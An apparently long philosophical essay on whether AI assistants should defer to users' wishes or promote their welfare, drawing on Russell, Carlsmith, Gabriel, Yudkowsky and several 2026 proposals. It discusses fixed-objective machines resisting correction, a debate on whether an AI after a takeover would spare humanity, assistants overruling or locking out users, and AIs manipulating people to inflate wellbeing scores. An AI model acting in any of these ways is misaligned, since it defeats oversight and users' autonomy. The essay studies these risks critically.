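The most familiar reason for deference is that people usually know their own lives best. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. The student knows whether she can retake the exam and how well she copes without sleep. People also make predictable mistakes when they judge for others. The patient architects in Cologne, for example, wrongly assumed that most people shared their patience.

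But this argument depends on people knowing more than the AI, and they may not always. Russell himself assumes that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, because they will consider more information and look further ahead. If knowledge were the only reason to defer to people, they would deserve less deference as AI improved.

If the AI knows that the level takes three hours, it can tell the student, and she can decide with the same information. It is harder for the AI to know better than she does how much the game matters to her, because most of its evidence about that comes from her own words and choices. She can still be wrong about this, since Abdel Haq and colleagues found that people sometimes change their minds about the same choice. The argument from knowledge therefore supports a strong presumption that she is right about what she cares about, but only a weak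 one that she is right about matters of fact.

Many people would think that overruling someone wrongs her, even if the assistant did know better on every point and she ended up better off. The well-informed user who wants help giving away her savings, for example, has made no mistake for the assistant to correct. If it stops her for her own good, it treats its judgement about how her life should go as more important than hers, although it is her life. Even someone who thinks that financial security is objectively good for her can accept this argument.

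Many ordinary people agree, as the libertarian paternalists in Bartling and colleagues' experiment showed. Their agreement doesn't make the view correct, and few people hold it without limits. For example, hardly anyone would object to pulling a stranger out of the path of a bus he hasn't seen.

Autonomy is also a much stronger objection to some forms of resistance than to others. An assistant that locks the student's console takes the decision away from her, while one that declines to explain the level leaves her free to play on, as a friend would by refusing to help and going to bed. But the difference shrinks as people come to rely on AI, because someone who can do little without an assistant loses a lot when it refuses.

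A third reason is that people in a free society disagree about the good life, and an AI that promoted one view of welfare would take sides. Russell thinks that an AI serving preferences automatically avoids this. If it maximises the sum of everyone's utility, its choices will reflect the supposedly communitarian values of Chinese people when only they are affected, and the supposed individualism of Americans when only they are. When an action affects both groups, whoever decides has to make a trade-off, whether or not the decider is an AI.

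Adding up utilities is less neutral than this suggests. Russell also says that if another person's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life should outweigh that belief "every time", which a sum can't guarantee. Suppose you would lose 1,000 units of utility by dying and each believer would gain 1 unit. With more than 1,000 believers, total utility would be higher if you were killed. The right to life is a moral judgement that Russell adds to the sum rather than derives from it, although nearly everyone shares it.

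The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more liberal way of handling disagreement in *Being nicer than Clippy*. He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main ambition is to make paperclips, which they store in their own backyards and warehouses. Their neighbours may find this a sad waste of money, but a liberal society leaves them alone, as it does Mormons, stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly their own "meddling preferences".

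To a liberal, the neighbours' annoyance is no reason to interfere with the paperclip makers, even if it exceeds the makers' enjoyment in total. So disagreement supports letting each person decide about her own life, which is different from maximising the satisfaction of everybody's preferences about everything. It is often hard to say what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith admits that his view depends on answers to unsettled questions about property and taxation. The view also has exceptions, since parents may not torture their children even in their own home.

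Russell's main argument for his approach is that people might not be able to correct a mistake in the objective they give a machine. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) holds that outside artificial settings such as a Go board, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective will act to prevent interference, because interference would make the objective harder to achieve. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that giving such a machine the wrong objective sets up a chess match between it and humanity, which humanity would lose.

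Suppose developers tell an assistant to maximise its users' health but leave friendship out of its objective. The assistant discourages late evenings with friends, and users' complaints make no difference because its objective does not depend on what they want. The problem is worse when the assistant has millions of users, because it makes the same mistake with all of them, whereas people running their own lives make many different mistakes.

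This is a strong argument against a fixed welfare target, but developers could also build an assistant that is uncertain about what is good for people. It could treat complaints as a sign that it has misjudged something, though it could still dismiss them more easily than Russell's machine could. If the student says she wants to go on playing, that is direct evidence about her preferences. It is evidence about her welfare only if she judges her welfare well, and the assistant may doubt the judgement of a tired person at one in the morning. Russell's machine faces a milder version of this problem, because it too has to allow for irrational behaviour. How far its uncertainty makes it accept correction depends on the mathematics of assistance games, models in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

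### Dependence, cruelty and envy

If machines did everything people asked, people might forget how to do anything for themselves. Russell replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that people don't want this in the long run, so a machine that serves their preferences would sometimes refuse to help. It might tell someone to tie his own shoelaces, as parents eventually tell a child.

This reply protects people's abilities, but it lets the machine refuse a direct request on the grounds that the person has deeper preferences. If a robot tells a man that it won't tie his shoes because he really wants to tie them himself, he may think it is acting like a paternalistic parent rather than deferring to him. The refusal counts as deference only if he would agree with it on reflection, and the machine has to guess whether he would.

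Russell also thinks that curiosity and skill survive because people have needed them, and that they may decay quickly once machines do all the work. He cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures. He calls such a future a disaster, but Forster's people might be content. If later generations grew up with no desire to learn, an AI that served only their preferences would have no reason to teach them. To explain why this is a disaster, Russell has to appeal to what people now want for their descendants, or to something that is good for people whether or not they want it.

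Some preferences are about making other people's lives worse. To see the problem, write Alice's utility as

U_Alice = w_Alice + c × w_Bob

where w is how well a person's own life goes and c is how much Alice cares about Bob. If she is fond of him, c is positive. If she enjoys his suffering or resents his success, c is negative. Now suppose that an act would lower w_Bob by 10 and leave everyone else's own life as it was, and that Alice has c = −1/2. Her utility rises by 5 and Bob's falls by 10:

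5 − 10 = −5

An AI that adds up utilities leaves Bob alone. But with three people like Alice, the total changes:

(3 × 5) − 10 = +5

Now the AI hurts Bob. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes to "zero out" these preferences, including sadism, pride and envy. In the formula, this means replacing any negative c with 0. The total is then −10 however many sadists there are, so the AI doesn't hurt Bob. Even Harsanyi excluded sadism and envy when he added up preferences across society.

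This seems clearly right for sadism, but envy is harder. Imagine a woman who earns half as much as a colleague for the same work and would be happier if his pay fell to match hers. Her c is negative, but she may be objecting to an injustice, and a rule based only on the sign of c would disregard her objection. Many people also want things whose value depends on having more than others, such as status. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists both these "positional goods" and the preferences of evil people as open research problems.

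The rule also misses meddling that comes from affection. Parents may want their adult son to leave his boyfriend because they sincerely believe he would be better off. Their c is positive, so zeroing out negative weights does not protect him. Ignoring all preferences about other people's private lives would protect him, but it would also ignore his parents' wish for him to be happy.

Whichever rule they choose, designers have to decide which preferences deserve to count, so the machine will contain some values that its designers put there. This is no reason to give up on Russell's approach, since nobody should want an AI that treats sadism as a reason to act.

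### Could a little concern for our preferences save us?

Russell's principles are for people who can still choose how to design their machines. Others worry about an AI that people have designed badly and can no longer control. Some of them expect such an AI to kill everyone because it would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop RLHF, thinks they are wrong to treat extinction as nearly certain. He estimates that an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and he wants to avoid one in any case.

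His reason is that even a slight concern for the preferences of "weak agents" that already exist might lead an AI to spare humanity. He thinks people have this concern, and would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to creatures with no power over them. An AI that controlled the solar system could spare humanity with a far smaller share. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times what humanity uses today.

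Humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe, and Christiano treats their kindness as evidence that other minds might have some too. Human kindness evolved without any deliberate effort to produce it. He adds that the more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely at least a few are kind, and that such a small amount of kindness is too slight a disadvantage for training to select against it.

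People's treatment of farm animals is an awkward case for Christiano. He says that we kill cows because it helps us achieve other goals, and that we wouldn't do it for arbitrarily small reasons. If he is right, a slightly kind AI would spare us only when it gained very little from our deaths.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that caring about the preferences of weak agents could mean too many different things. An AI might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the people who worded theirs most carefully would survive. It isn't clear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up. Soares thinks that helping people properly means finding out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and that very few possible forms of concern would lead an AI to do this. He also doubts that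 humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship instead of giving them what they wanted.

Christiano replies that normal kindness includes paying attention to how the other party reacts. If we try to help some creatures and they really dislike it, we try something else. A helper can see that people don't want to die without a theory of what they would want after long reflection. He accepts that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way those people considered as bad as murder, but he thinks most of us would ask first.

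Soares worries more about creatures who accept help than about those who hate it. Their preferences may not be very consistent, so they might endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers with foolish philosophies might permanently commit to them if given the power to do so. Another participant replied that a helper with this worry could leave the creatures alone, or could care about how they themselves want to reflect and change. The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an uncontrolled AI would keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred.

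Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where researchers discuss AI risk, mainly doubts whether an AI's concern for the preferences of existing agents would last. He thinks that ideas such as "existing", "agent" and "preference" may stop making sense to an AI as it becomes more powerful and thinks harder about them. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that people today do nothing for the gods who live in the sky. We stopped because we no longer think there is anything there to care about, not because we became crueller. An AI might similarly decide that it makes no sense to favour the minds that happen to exist over others that could exist. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he would come to this view himself.

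Christiano doesn't believe that people would lose 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing beings if they had a long time to reflect. Another participant argued that a kind AI would steer its own development away from any result it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the result could horrify him without horrifying the AI.

Another critic asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also take slight pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano conceded that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He was arguing only against the assumption that it would be completely indifferent.

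Nobody in this exchange could reliably estimate how kind an AI would be, because they had only one intelligent species to go on, but their disagreement about preferences is more instructive. Neither Christiano nor Soares would be satisfied with a helper that only grants wishes. Christiano relies on the helper to notice when people object and stop. That would probably prevent an AI from killing people who can say they want to live, but it would protect them much less from a gradual change that nobody objects to until it is too late.

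### Niceness towards those with other values

It may matter a great deal that Christiano's imagined AI cares about people's preferences and not just their welfare. An AI could create a huge amount of welfare without keeping any of the people alive now. Carlsmith makes this point about utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so in theory a utilitarian with enough power would use the atoms in them to build something happier. In this respect the utilitarian resembles "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would turn people into paperclips.

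Carlsmith thinks both of them lack niceness, by which he means responding directly to the preferences of others. To a nice agent, the fact that some aliens don't want to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, even if something better could take their place. A right to life would protect the aliens just as well, but niceness also gives the agent a reason to help them on their own terms when it would give up little by doing so, even with projects it considers pointless. Carlsmith imagines a man who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation that uses all its resources to make paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. The man likes fun much more than paperclips, but Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave the inhabitants alone and not convert their factories.

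An agent could take niceness to the extreme and aim only to satisfy everybody's preferences. This is pure preference utilitarianism, and Carlsmith sees why it attracts people who don't believe in objective moral truths and don't want to impose their own will on the world. He rejects it because of what it implies about possible people, paperclip maximisers and sadists.

If the preferences of people who don't yet exist count, it is hard to exclude any imaginable being, and for every being who wants one thing there is another who wants the opposite. If only existing beings count, enough distant paperclip maximisers could oblige us to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even if they would never find out. Enough sadists could also oblige us to create suffering in a patch of desert that none of them will ever see. Russell's proposal would remove the sadists from the calculation,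 but we would be removing them because of our own values, which were not supposed to play a role in pure preference utilitarianism. Carlsmith still feels some of the appeal of pure preference utilitarianism, and he remains committed to giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake.

Niceness doesn't guarantee a good future either. People could respect one another's property, obey the law and pass laws democratically in a world that has lost love, joy and even consciousness. Carlsmith concludes that love, joy and consciousness will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them, even if those agents are nice to everyone who wants something else.

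## The case for an AI that promotes welfare

Carlsmith's fear of a future without love or joy gives designers a reason to build AI that cares directly about how well people's lives go, and not only about what they want. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, compared this option with five others in 2020. An AI could do

- what a person instructs it to do,
- what she intends it to do,
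- what her behaviour reveals that she prefers,
- what she would want if she were rational and informed,
- what is objectively in her interest, or
- what it morally ought to do, by the lights of a person or a society.

Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences. An AI that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas when everything he touched turned to gold. An AI that follows intentions will follow foolish or cruel ones too. Revealed preferences include the choices of addicts, and they are a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, because people rarely face emergencies. Information and clear reasoning remove some mistakes, but a rational, well-informed person can still want to harm herself.

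An AI that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. Gabriel uses "interests" to mean things like health, security, education, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. He thinks psychologists and economists can collect data on these interests, and that people disagree about them much less than about which goals are rational. He also expects an AI that respects everyone's interests to be less likely to harm other people.

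Gabriel still considers this target incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent person may be in a society's interest, but an AI should do neither. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether future people and animals count. He therefore prefers an AI that follows moral principles, which can combine a user's instructions with limits based on people's interests.

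These objections show that there is more to morality than welfare. They don't settle what an assistant should do when a user's wishes conflict with her own good and nobody else is affected. Gabriel's list of interests includes autonomy, which gives the assistant some reason to defer to her even then. But if autonomy is only one good among several, a large enough gain in health could outweigh it.

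### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson don't equate welfare with satisfied preferences, but they think people's preferences are often good evidence of what is good for them. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that this is the best reason for governments to respond to what people want, and he sees little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of welfare. The main argument for a welfare-promoting AI applies the same idea to assistants. If what people want matters chiefly because it indicates what is good for them, an assistant with better evidence should use that evidence.

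Better evidence doesn't make a person's own choice worthless. Suppose the assistant knows about the student's exam and is 80 per cent confident that going to bed is better for her than finishing the level. She hears all the facts and chooses to play on. Suppose also that people in her position pick the better option 70 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that bed is better is now

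(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The assistant should be less confident than before, but it should still think she is making a mistake. If people in her position pick the better option 90 per cent of the time, the result is different:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

The assistant should conclude that the person it is helping is probably right. In this simple model, it changes its mind in response to her choice whenever her reliability is greater than its initial confidence. So an assistant that cares only about welfare will often do what a deferential one does, especially when people know things about themselves that it doesn't.

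It is hard to say how reliable she is, however. She has to be trying to benefit herself and be a good judge of how to do it, and Hausman also requires her to have true beliefs about her options, as Hersch explains in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*

Checking whether a person judges her own good competently requires some idea of what is good for her. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people's lives better and illness makes them worse, which economists can agree on without settling on a theory of welfare. Hersch objects that platitudes support other kinds of evidence just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and figures on life expectancy or literacy. When these measures conflict over a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust one over the others. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare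 Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that nobody has yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available.

Both objections weaken the case for relying on preferences alone. But Hersch's objection is also a problem for an AI that looks beyond them. An assistant that considers what the student wants, how satisfied she says she is and how well she sleeps will sometimes find that these conflict, and it can't use platitudes to decide which to believe.

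The argument also assumes that people's preferences matter mainly as evidence of their welfare. Anyone who thinks that overruling a person wrongs her, even when it benefits her, will reject this assumption, no matter how good the AI's evidence is.

### Deciding which choices to discard

Many economists are reluctant to judge welfare by anything except choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to judge it by choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They describe each decision by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone evaluating the result, such as the time of the decision, the default option or how the options are presented. The economist discards decisions made under suspect conditions. Roughly, one option is then better for a person than another if, in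 the remaining decisions, she never chooses the other when both are available.

*Which choices merit deference* gives an example about self-control. Norah chooses an apple when she picks her snack well in advance, but a less healthy snack when she is about to eat. If an economist considers both decisions, neither snack counts as better for her, because she sometimes chooses each over the other. If the economist discards the later decision, the apple counts as better. Discarding the earlier decision gives the opposite result.

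If the method discards no choices, it never overrules one, but it may be unable to rank many of the options. Someone who wants a clearer answer needs a reason to discard some choices. One reason Bernheim and Rangel accept is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, Americans in Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can't treat this as evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel also discard the choices that addicts make around cues they associate with the drug, citing evidence that repeated use disrupts the brain system that learns to predict rewards from such cues. They would look instead at choices the addict makes in other conditions, such as when committing to a course of action in advance.

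Norah is different because she can see both snacks and knows what they are. Some economists would still discard her later decision if they had evidence that being about to eat makes people impulsive and that distance helps them deliberate. But being impulsive is not the same as being misinformed, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that one might equally say people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overintellectualise it from a distance. They concede that choices alone cannot show which account is right.

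Norah can't settle this by saying which of her decisions should count, because she would have to say so before the moment of eating, which is also when she chose the apple. If we are unsure whether to trust decisions made in advance, we can't use another one to settle the question.

Critics conclude that economists make a value judgment when they pick which conditions make a choice suspect. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects to the common practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. The practice implicitly treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. An article on the London School of Economics blog questions whether there is always a correct answer to reconstruct. Norah's desires for health and for something tasty may be too vague to determine a single right balance, so she may balance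 them differently on two occasions without making a mistake either time. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, ask economists to state openly which values they rely on. They warn that defining welfare in advance may conflict with the principle that individuals are the authority on their own good, which they consider the value most worth keeping.

The evaluator also has to decide how much of the future to count. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) scores an intervention by adding up a person's welfare over time while giving less weight to later periods. The discount factor and the number of periods belong to the evaluator, not to the person. Earlier, stopping the game cost the student 4 units of enjoyment at night and brought her 6 units of benefit the next day. If γ is the weight on the next day, the score for stopping is

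−4 + 6γ

The score is +1.4 with γ = 0.9, so she should stop, but −1 with γ = 0.5, so she should play on. An evaluator who counted only tonight would get −4. The evaluators reach these different scores even though none of them has misread her choices.

The critics are right that somebody has to make a judgement, but some judgements are much safer than others. Hardly anyone would take the tourist's step into the road as a guide to what the tourist wants. Economists who study sales taxes make a similar, fairly modest assumption when they treat purchases as a guide to what shoppers want only if the displayed price includes the tax, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) explains. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest checking whether a conclusion changes when the doubtful choices are included. An assistant could do the same. It would have good reason to discount the student's belief that the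 level takes twenty minutes, but much less reason to discount everything she wants after midnight.

For some people, such as young children and those with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would then substitute the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact. A language model that predicts what most people prefer could easily supply these substitutes, but it would often be wrong about people with unusual tastes.

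### Two proposals to train AI for wellbeing

Two groups of researchers proposed in 2026 that developers should train language models to improve people's lives. In May, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a broad research programme in *Positive Alignment*. *Positive Alignment* compares current work on AI safety to most twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness but rarely what makes a life good. The researchers want AI that remains safe but also actively supports human flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means for them.

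Laukkonen and colleagues would evaluate both the model and its effects on users. To test a model's moral reasoning, they point to the MoReBench benchmark, which uses experts' criteria to grade how a model reasons through a moral problem under five ethical frameworks and what it concludes. For users, they want studies that track changes in mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction over time. They would also track users' independence, skills and resilience, because an assistant can make people feel better while making them dependent on it.

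Such studies are slow, so developers would also need early signs of long-term benefit. One is whether a user feels more competent, more in control and more connected to other people afterwards. Another is whether she can now do the task herself. Helping a student write an essay, instead of writing it for her, gets the essay done and also makes the next one easier.

Proponents would change every stage of training. Developers would start by writing tests for flourishing and would add more training data about cooperation, relationships and the ethics of different cultures. In later training, separate reward models could score traits such as honesty and helpfulness instead of combining them in one number. Records of interactions over very long periods could teach a model when to disagree and when to step back. The assistant could also distinguish a user's lasting projects from her passing impulses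 in its memory, and give the projects priority.

This is more an agenda than a design. Some parts, such as a filter for training data that can tell moral depth from politeness, are far from anything developers could test.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in *Position*, published in August. They ask each provider to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. They don't object to training on immediate preferences for coding or summarising, but they are concerned about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer a person likes may not be the one that helps.

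They would measure whether users later regret what they did, see their situation more clearly and make progress towards their goals. Researchers could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. At first, developers would use the answers only to evaluate the mode. They would train on them once they had shown that the measures worked.

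Anderson and colleagues illustrate the training problem with a user who keeps asking whether somebody is romantically interested in her. Each time, the assistant tells her that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable and would please a rater, but after several weeks of them she still hasn't faced the situation. They suggest three kinds of training signal that could register the harm:

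- The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or to see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features really predict better outcomes.
- A more expensive signal comes from a second model, which learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
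- The most expensive compares whole conversations and favours those that leave people with less regret or more clarity. Developers have to wait for the outcomes.

The second model lets training reward progress before the outcome is known. One way to do this is potential-based shaping, which gives the assistant a bonus after each answer equal to the change in the predicted outcome. Say the prediction starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after an empty reassurance, rises to 0.7 after a frank answer, and is set to 0 when the conversation ends. The bonuses are

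−0.1 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.5

If the prediction had instead gone from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.3 to 0, the bonuses would have been

+0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.5

The bonuses add up to the same total on every path, because the intermediate predictions cancel. With them, the assistant learns sooner which answers helped, but which conversations score best overall still depends on the reward developers give for the final outcome. If developers reward the wrong outcome, shaping trains the assistant towards it faster.

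A provider could instead instruct an existing model to challenge users more, without retraining it. Anderson and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because a model trained for immediate approval would still tend to depart from those instructions.

### Who defines flourishing

Both groups accept that people disagree about the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise hedonistic, desire-based, objective list and perfectionist theories, the last of which hold that people flourish by developing virtues and exercising their capacities well. They decline to choose among them because they think the elements support one another. For instance, virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

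This is often true, but an assistant needs guidance most when the elements conflict. A woman might be deciding whether to give up a job she loves to care for her father. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Confucian traditions stress obligations within relationships, while existentialists stress authorship of one's own life. Combining her sense of meaning and her enjoyment into one score requires giving each a weight, and those weights may determine what the assistant encourages her to do. Gabriel is probably right that nearly everyone values both relationships and autonomy, but that doesn't settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

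Both groups answer that the user should decide. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from expert judgement but makes the final choice. They also want communities to be able to adapt models to their own values. These two ideas can conflict, since a religious community's model might steer a doubting member back towards the faith. If consent is what makes guidance acceptable, the member herself has to consent.

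Anderson and colleagues would let each user pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the assistant disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it. This makes it harder for a provider to covertly impose a moral doctrine, though people's stated goals are often vague enough to support several kinds of advice.

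### Scores that are noisy, intrusive or easy to inflate

A conversation's effect on someone's welfare is hard to measure with a follow-up survey, because many other things happen to a person in the intervening weeks and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A provider that asks about users' marriages and regrets also collects very sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues accept both points. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. They would also collect as little information as possible, and only from volunteers.

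Current practice does have drawbacks too, but this doesn't establish that follow-up answers are accurate enough to train on. A provider could learn more by randomly assigning volunteers to the wellbeing mode or the ordinary one, since other events in their lives would then tend to average out. It would still learn much more about the average user than about any individual.

Even an accurate record of how people feel could be a bad target. A chatbot might soothe a user into accepting a miserable job, and a far more capable AI might give people a drug that keeps them content. In both cases, an AI rewarded for reported satisfaction would have succeeded. Hedonists might accept the drug if the pleasure were real and lasting, but people who would refuse Nozick's experience machine would presumably refuse the drug too.

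Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as how well people function over time, not how good they feel at the moment, so an assistant that only cheers people up wouldn't count as promoting it. They point out that an athlete's hard training session can hurt and still be good for her. They also note that people get used to short-term boosts, so a follow-up some weeks later might show that an assistant only cheers people up.

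Waiting longer to follow up doesn't help if the effect lasts. People who keep taking the drug will still be content at the follow-up, and an assistant can lower a user's regret by convincing her that she never had a better option. Anderson and colleagues would therefore set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, separate from the wellbeing score. Developers can enforce these limits only to the extent that they can detect manipulation.

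Measuring skills, independence and resilience, as Laukkonen and colleagues propose, would make the score harder to inflate with a drug. But it would also bring back the disagreement about flourishing, because some people would rather be content than resilient, and giving them a lower score for that means taking a side. Making a measure rely less on how people feel makes it harder for an AI to manipulate, but more dependent on somebody's view of how people should live.

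### Does opting in remove the paternalism?

Both proposals rely on consent to answer the charge of paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help her act on her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The difference is real. If the student turned on a coach in the afternoon and told it she wanted to pass her exam, the coach is following her instructions when it urges her to go to bed.

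But she did not design the coach. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these choices. Beshears and colleagues' study of retirement plans suggests how large the effect of a default might be. If the wellbeing mode is off by default, many people who would want it may never use it, and if it is on by default, many will have it without having chosen it. The provider also chooses which outcomes to measure and how to weight them. Anderson and colleagues would make providers disclose what each mode optimises for, but most users are unlikely to study the details.

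Opting in also gives one of the student's decisions authority over another. At one in the morning she may want to switch from the coach to the concierge. Anderson and colleagues would let her, so the coach mode can delay her and present objections but can't keep her from the game. Developers could protect her better by making her wait until morning to switch, but they would then be favoring her afternoon decision over her later one. Her decision to turn on the coach doesn't by itself justify making her wait, for the same reason that Norah can't settle in advance which of her decisions should count.

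An opt-in mode that users can override immediately removes the most objectionable kind of paternalism, which is imposing a view of welfare on people who never asked for it. The remaining paternalism lies in how people choose the defaults and define the measures of welfare, where users will find it harder to notice. The override also limits what the mode can achieve, because the people who most need coaching late at night may be the quickest to turn it off.

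## Positions between deference and welfare

If the student switches off her AI coach at one in the morning, it can accept her decision or try to get around it. Some philosophers and AI researchers have looked for a goal for AI assistants that avoids this choice. An assistant could serve the preferences she would have under better conditions, follow the standards of a role such as tutor or adviser, or protect her ability to do whatever she turns out to want.

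### What a person would want under better conditions

Harsanyi judged what is good for people by their "true" preferences, not by the "manifest" preferences that show in their behaviour. True preferences are informed preferences formed in a good state of mind for choosing.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. He framed the question this way because a map can be good for someone who is lost even though someone who knew everything would have no use for it. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and will find milk hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would advise the ordinary one to want clear liquids.

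Idealising people's preferences is most attractive when it only corrects a plain mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligent AI that would extend this kind of help to all of humanity. It would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together.

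We can take the student's wish to finish the last level through the same steps:

- If she knew that the level takes three hours, she would probably rather save the game and go to bed.
- If she thought about it for longer, she might see that she could finish it after the exam, with a friend who is stuck at the same place.
- If she were more like the person she wishes she were, she might not want to play at all. She dislikes her habit of starting games to avoid worrying, and tonight's wish comes partly from that habit.
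- If she had spent many more years living and arguing with other people, she might decide that exams had never deserved so much of her youth, or that games hadn't.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, and "spread" for how unpredictable the result is. The student would agree at once that the three hours matter, so this correction has a short distance and little spread. Both are large by the end of the list. He also uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.

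He would let our distant future selves forbid things more easily than demand them. If our much wiser descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and if those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop and call a programmer.

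### Strangers and rival ideals

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare two lives properly, the ideal self has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For example, someone who remembers working as a cook and a gardener can't also know what it is like to be a young monk who has never imagined life outside the monastery. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all at once, and her preferences might then depend on how the memories came back.

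Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this information might have a different character, and that it is unclear why her opinion should have authority over the person she used to be. Railton's version makes the ideal self an adviser, so she doesn't simply impose her own tastes. But an adviser can be unsympathetic, and Sobel worries that she might see her ordinary life much as we would see life after a serious brain injury, and conclude that it was not worth living.

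A person may also have several ideal selves who disagree. If the student first learns about a cousin who failed an exam and never recovered, she may become more cautious and give less weight to what she later learns about the pleasures of taking risks. Learning the same facts in the opposite order could make her bolder. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about Fred. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer and we want to know what AI he would build, he needs years of education first. He would probably build different AIs depending on how his life went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become.

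These problems matter most when somebody uses the ideal self to overrule the real one. If an assistant closes the game and tells the student that this is what she really wants, it replaces her decision with its own prediction. The claim is hard for her to dispute, because any objection can count as evidence that she isn't yet ideal. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to serve others' "real" selves can ignore or bully their actual ones. Somebody must also decide which information and moods belong in the ideal, just as economists must decide which choices to discard. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences themselves can't settle either question.

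Yudkowsky's rule for friends is that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. This rule would prevent most of the abuse. A helper who follows it can tell the student about the three hours but can't act on what she might think after another decade. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to a superhuman AI. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on his orders would be little better than a murderer. That view is reasonable for deadly wishes, but it removes the protection of Fred's actual agreement when the helper is most powerful.

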